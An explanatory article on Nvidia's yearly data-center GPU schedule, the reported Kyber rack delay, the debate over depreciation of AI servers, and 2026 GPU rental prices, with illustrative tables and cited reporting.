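Investors learned little from the Rubin keynote, partly because Nvidia now publishes its plans years ahead. It used to release a new data-center GPU about every two years. In October 2023 it showed investors a yearly schedule, which Huang confirmed the following spring. Nvidia's customers have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on its earlier chips and need them to keep earning money while better ones appear every year.

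### From Hopper to Feynman

The table starts with the H100, the first chip of the Hopper generation that preceded Blackwell. The last two delivery dates are plans.

| Product | Announcement | First deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| H100 (Hopper) | March 2022 | October 2022 |
| H200 (Hopper upgrade) | November 2023 | second quarter of 2024 |
| Blackwell | March 2024 | November 2024 |
| Blackwell Ultra | March 2025 | July 2025 |
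| Rubin | named June 2024, detailed January 2026 | August 2026 |
| Rubin Ultra | named June 2024 | second half of 2027 |
| Feynman | named March 2025 | 2028 |

Nvidia's release schedule is yearly only if it includes upgrades to existing designs. The H200 was an H100 with more and faster memory, and Blackwell Ultra had more memory and faster four-bit arithmetic than Blackwell. Entirely new designs take longer. Blackwell arrived 25 months after Hopper, and Rubin 21 months after Blackwell.

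Even those four months are mostly due to Blackwell's delay. In May 2024 Huang told investors that shipments would begin that summer. In August Nvidia disclosed that it had changed the chip's mask, the stencil a factory uses to print the circuits, because too few of the finished chips worked. Huang later said the design flaw was entirely Nvidia's fault. If Blackwell had shipped three months earlier, the gap before Blackwell would have been 22 months and the gap before Rubin 24.

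Nvidia clearly names future products earlier than it used to. It named Rubin 26 months before delivering it, and Feynman about three years before it is due. Detailed specifications still come much later. The CES announcement was early by Nvidia's calendar, but it gave customers about the usual notice. Buyers of both the H100 and Rubin had about seven months between the specifications and the first deliveries. If Huang had waited until GTC, Rubin's buyers would have had five.

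AMD announced its own yearly schedule in June 2024, the day after Huang named Rubin. AMD has roughly kept to that schedule, releasing new accelerators in late 2024, mid-2025 and the third quarter of 2026, and it plans to release the MI500 series in 2027. Google has not promised yearly releases, but its sixth and seventh generations of TPU became generally available to cloud customers eleven months apart.

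### The Kyber rack

Nvidia designed a new cabinet for Rubin Ultra, called Kyber, which holds 144 GPUs instead of 72. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (2026) relayed a claim by SemiAnalysis in July that Kyber was more than a year late. The delay was reportedly caused by one circuit board, the midplane, which carries every link between the GPUs and the switches. Trade analyses describe the board as nearly a square metre in area, with 78 layers. According to 龙 in *SemiAnalysis再度盘前爆料*, Nvidia could use cables instead, but it would need more than 20,000, making the rack over 30% heavier.

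SemiAnalysis also reported that Nvidia had dropped a stopgap that bolted two of its current racks back to back, after cloud companies objected to the odd design and the work of running it. Nvidia had meanwhile replaced the planned Rubin Ultra package, which had four pieces of computing silicon, with a smaller one that has two. If all of this is right, the largest Rubin Ultra rack in 2027 would contain 144 such pieces (72 × 2), a quarter of the 576 that Nvidia had planned for Kyber.

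Nvidia could in principle link several racks instead. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026), in *Nvidia*, described two multi-rack systems from GTC, the Rubin Ultra NVL576 and the Feynman NVL1152. But the NVL576 needs optical links between its eight racks, and SemiAnalysis expected those links to delay the system or limit it to small numbers.

Nvidia told Tom's Hardware that its "roadmap is intact," but the publication could not establish whether Nvidia meant the original plan or a revised one. A week later, Huang promised "giant amounts" of Vera Rubin but did not address Kyber (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*). Suppliers in Taiwan thought a Kyber delay was unlikely to change Nvidia's chip schedule or its dominance (Tu, 2026, *Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact*).

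Nvidia's reply and the SemiAnalysis report could both be accurate. Nvidia could deliver Rubin Ultra chips on schedule in 2027 by putting them in the current rack, which it has already used for Blackwell, Blackwell Ultra and Rubin. Customers would then get a much smaller improvement than they had planned for.

### What commentators worried about in January

In a CES report published in Malay Mail, AFP described Nvidia's "furious pace" of updates and asked whether the companies building AI models could afford to stay current. Hoffman wrote in Semafor that faster releases would add to anxieties about the value of old chips. Hoffman added that this value supports much of the AI economy, including "CoreWeave's entire business model".

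CoreWeave buys the GPUs it rents out largely with borrowed money, and it has offered them to lenders as security. If the chips lose value faster than CoreWeave repays the loans, they cover less of the remaining debt. Long contracts protect CoreWeave for a time, because most of its customers sign up for several years and must pay even if a better chip comes out. If a contract lasts four years and CoreWeave expects to use the chip for six, most of the risk is in the last two years.

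Hoffman's concern applies to yearly releases in general more than to the CES announcement, which did not bring Rubin's delivery forward.

### Depreciation

A company that buys equipment spreads the price over the equipment's useful life, the number of years it expects to use it, and records a share as an expense each year. This expense is called depreciation. For a $60 billion fleet of AI servers, depreciation is $10 billion a year over six years or $20 billion a year over three. The company has paid the same $60 billion either way, but its reported profit over the first three years is $30 billion higher in total if it chooses the longer life.

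Companies may also record more depreciation in the early years. The last column of the table uses a standard method in which the yearly charge falls steadily from 6/21 of the cost in the first year to 1/21 in the sixth.

| Year | Six years, equal charges | Three years, equal charges | Six years, falling charges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 billion | $20 billion | $17.1 billion |
| 2 | $10 billion | $20 billion | $14.3 billion |
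| 3 | $10 billion | $20 billion | $11.4 billion |
| 4 | $10 billion | none | $8.6 billion |
| 5 | $10 billion | none | $5.7 billion |
| 6 | $10 billion | none | $2.9 billion |

The large cloud companies once depreciated their servers over three or four years and now use five or six, according to *Hyperscaler depreciation* (Cooper, 2026). Microsoft, Alphabet and CoreWeave use six. In early 2025 Amazon cut the useful life of some of its equipment from six years to five, citing the faster pace of AI technology. In the same few weeks Meta extended the useful life of most of its servers to five and a half years, which reduced its 2025 depreciation by about $2.9 billion.

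Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta together already record about $116 billion a year in depreciation, nearly double the figure two years earlier, according to *AI支出热潮是否正在埋下“贬值定时炸弹”？* (李佳, 2026). It also puts their combined capital spending for 2026 at about $750 billion. Most of that equipment has barely begun to appear in the depreciation figures.

### Michael Burry's criticism and the replies

In late 2025 Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crash, accused the large cloud companies of choosing useful lives that are too long. He called this "one of the more common frauds of the modern era" and estimated that it would hide $176 billion of depreciation between 2026 and 2028. That is almost $59 billion a year, about half of what the four companies now record.

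That November, Nvidia's Colette Kress told investors that the company's A100 chips, launched in 2020, were still running at full utilization. CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, said that when a contract for some H100s ended, the company rented them out again at 95% of the original price. Both companies depend on customers and lenders believing that old chips stay valuable, so independent evidence matters more than their statements.

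Some evidence of how long older Nvidia chips last comes from the dates when cloud companies stopped offering them. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) counts about seven years for the K80, eight for the V100 at Microsoft and nine for the P100 at Google. The 9% annual failure rate that critics often cite for the H100 comes from interruptions to a training run at Meta, many of which a restart could fix. A university computing center with 448 A100s and 608 H100s had to replace only six of them, an annual rate of 0.36% for the A100 and 0.82% for the H100.

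Cooper thinks the useful lives are defensible for a different reason. A company estimates how long it will use the equipment itself, so two companies can choose different lives for the same server and both be right. A company that plans to sell early should also subtract the expected resale price from the cost it depreciates. If the owner of the $60 billion fleet expected to sell it for $24 billion after three years, its yearly charge would be $12 billion, much closer to $10 billion than to $20 billion.

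Companies that choose too long a life also have to correct it eventually. Amazon recorded about $920 million of charges for equipment it retired early. But under the accounting rules, a company that changes its estimate spreads the remaining cost over the remaining life and does not restate earlier profits. If the owner of the $60 billion fleet has charged $10 billion a year for three years and then decides that the servers will last only one more, it must charge the remaining $30 billion in that single year. Investors would see three years of good profits followed by a sharp drop, although the servers had been losing value all along.

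Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued in November 2026 that better software can keep old hardware productive for longer. Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, replied that this does not settle whether the accounting is right, or whether the chips were a good investment, since a chip can run for eight years without earning back its price.

Zeoli agrees with Burry that current profits look too high, but attributes this to the timing of depreciation rather than to the six-year lifespan. A GPU earns most of its money early, while the large cloud companies record the same depreciation expense every year. In the first row of the table, a six-year life with depreciation that falls over time gives a first-year expense of $17.1 billion, much closer to the three-year figure than to the $10 billion recorded when depreciation is spread evenly. Burry could therefore be wrong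 about how long the chips last and still be roughly right about how much the companies' early profits are overstated.

### When an old chip stops being worth running

An owner should keep running a chip as long as its rental income covers the cost of power, space and upkeep. The original purchase price doesn't matter, because switching the chip off does not recover it.

In an illustrative case, an H100 uses 1.6 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity costs about 13 cents an hour. If space costs another 30 cents and upkeep 17 cents, the total is 60 cents. If customers rent the chip 80% of the time, its owner must charge at least 75 cents an hour to cover these costs.

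In mid-October 2026 customers paid $2.74 an hour in rent. After running costs, the owner would keep about $1.59 an hour, averaged over every hour of the year, or nearly $14,000 annually. The rent would have to fall by 73% before switching the chip off made sense.

At a rent of $1.50, the owner would keep only 60 cents an hour. If the chip and its share of the server cost $40,000, depreciation over six years comes to 76 cents an hour, so the owner would report a loss on the chip. The owner should still run the chip, because switching it off would lose the 60 cents and leave the depreciation unchanged.

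A better chip lowers the rent that owners can charge for the old one. If a new chip does four times the work and rents for $8, nobody who can get one should pay more than $2 to rent the old one. When the new chips are sold out, customers will pay more than $2.

Where a site has no spare power, a better chip can also replace an old one that still covers its costs. The H100 above earns about $1 an hour for each kilowatt it uses. If a newer chip would earn $3 an hour per kilowatt after running costs and its own purchase price, the owner would make more by replacing the H100. The owner could then move the H100 to a site with spare power or sell it, since a chip with years of use left would still have some resale value.

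### What rents showed in 2026

At GTC in March 2025 Huang joked that once Blackwell was shipping in volume, "you couldn't give Hoppers away". Eighteen months later the H100 rented for $3.28 an hour, 22% more than a month before, according to *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026). Companies that could not get enough Blackwell or Rubin chips were reportedly turning to older ones. By then Huang was describing Nvidia's chips as durable, productive assets in high demand.

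The table adds figures from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) and Сизов's *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report. The company Ornn sells data on these prices, and the B200 is a Blackwell GPU.

| Chip | Date in 2026 | Rent per hour | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | early August | $2.69 | Ornn's index |
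| H100 | 7 September | $3.28 | Ornn's index |
| H100 | 16 October | $2.74 | completed rentals |
| H100 | mid-October | $3.53 | median advertised price |
| B200 | early September | $6.38 | Ornn's index |
| B200 | early December | $8.92 | Ornn's index |
| B200 | early September | $5.52 | SemiAnalysis's index |
| B200 | early December | $6.62 | SemiAnalysis's index |

The table's September and October figures for H100 rents come from different indexes, so the lower October figure doesn't show that rents fell. The index behind the October figure of $2.74 had risen 4.6% in 30 days, so it was at about $2.62 in mid-September, when Ornn's was probably above $3. Comparisons within one index are safer. B200 rents rose 40% over three months on Ornn's index and 20% on SemiAnalysis's.

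These prices are strong evidence against a three-year life. An owner who wrote off the first H100s over three years would have valued them at nothing by late 2025, yet a year later each could still earn about $14,000 a year. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* reports that the rented share of listed A100s, which are older still, rose from 74% in March to 90% in September, even as the number listed rose.

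One reason is that some customers do not care which chip runs their jobs. AI models with published parameters can run on any suitable machine, and jobs such as testing a model overnight can wait. Ornn calculated that on one such model a fully used A100 could produce a million tokens for 12 cents, compared with 27 cents for an H100 and 15 cents for a B200. The A100 was cheapest because its rent is so low, but the comparison combines tests that different people ran with different software. On another model, which uses all its parameters for every token, the B200 was cheapest at 16 cents and the A100 was the most expensive of the three at an estimated 28 cents.

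Rental prices give less support to charging the same depreciation every year. Some cloud companies asked about $8 an hour for an H100 in 2023, roughly three times what customers paid in October 2026. Ornn's estimates for long contracts suggest that Blackwell will follow a similar path, with a B200 renting in the fourth and fifth years from now for only 31% of the current monthly rate. At the September price, that would be about $2 an hour, probably enough to keep the chip running but far less than it earned at first. These figures are analysts' estimates, not prices agreed between traders.

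The 2026 prices also come from a shortage, when it is easiest for an old chip to earn money. Late in the year there were signs that the shortage might be ending. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a "sudden overhang of supply" in November. Parekh reported that SpaceX had cut its rent for Blackwell chips from $15.50 an hour to about $11 while Anthropic was returning some. In December brokers told The Information that some AI start-ups were quietly trying to rent out servers they had committed to and no longer needed.

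The price indexes had not shown a general fall by early December. Ornn's head of markets told TechCrunch that short-notice rents had dipped once, after the US government restricted remote access to advanced chips for Chinese users. One cloud executive estimated that the restrictions might return a gigawatt of computing to the market. According to Сизов, the executive did not think that was enough to cause a glut. Private discounts and subletting may take time to appear in an index, so both kinds of evidence could be accurate. A better test will come when customers can get all the Rubin systems they want. If H100 rents then stay well above 75 cents, lives of six years or more will look sensible even without a shortage.

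### Who pays for the yearly pace

Companies whose older chips still earn money can more easily afford the yearly releases AFP asked about, because they do not have to replace a whole fleet each year to use the newest chips. They can add new chips for their most demanding work and leave the rest to older machines. Replacing a sixth of the $60 billion fleet each year would cost its owner $10 billion a year.

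Expanding a chip fleet is harder to afford than replacing old chips. *AI's payback math* (Chang, 2026) reported that Amazon's free cash flow, the money left after its investments, was negative over the year to June 2026 for the first time since 2023. At December's rents, a cloud company could recover the price of a chip in about nine months, according to *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (CFi.CN, 2026). A B200 rented around the clock at $8.92 an hour would bring in about $58,600 in that time. But this excludes running costs, and companies that signed long contracts at lower rents do not receive the December price.

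Customers who rent chips are in a worse position. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, found that GPU rents rose during 2026 while cheap models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic made token prices plunge. A company that rents chips and sells tokens therefore pays more for each hour and earns less for each token. Newer chips produce more tokens per hour, which gives the company a reason to pay for the latest generation. But it cannot pay rising rents indefinitely if token prices keep falling, so today's high rents may not last.

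A yearly schedule also makes delays more expensive. A chip earns the most before its successor arrives, and a late data center does not delay the successor. Under the falling charges in the earlier table, $60 billion of servers would lose about $8.6 billion of value during six months in a warehouse. CFi.CN reported concern that Nvidia and its rivals might soon supply more chips than data centers could install.

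Yearly releases give suppliers less time to recover their investments. If a manufacturer spends $300 million on equipment to make parts for one design and supplies 15,000 racks a year, the equipment costs $10,000 per rack if the design sells for two years and $20,000 if it sells for one. Nvidia eased this problem by keeping the same basic rack for three products. Kyber would end that arrangement. A supplier can also delay a product even when the chip designers finish on time, as happened with the midplane.

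Rivals have to match Nvidia's yearly releases with far less money. Designing an advanced accelerator takes roughly three years, so releasing one every year requires about three teams working at once. Nvidia can spread that cost over data-center sales more than twelve times AMD's. But if Nvidia promises too much, a rival gets an opening. According to 龙, SemiAnalysis thought that without Kyber, AMD's MI500X or a future TPU could link more chips together than Rubin Ultra.

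Nvidia also bears some of the risk. It has promised up to $118 billion in guarantees to support cloud customers, CFi.CN reported. If a new generation of chips pushed rents down so far that those customers could not pay their bills, Nvidia would have to cover part of the loss on chips it had already sold.
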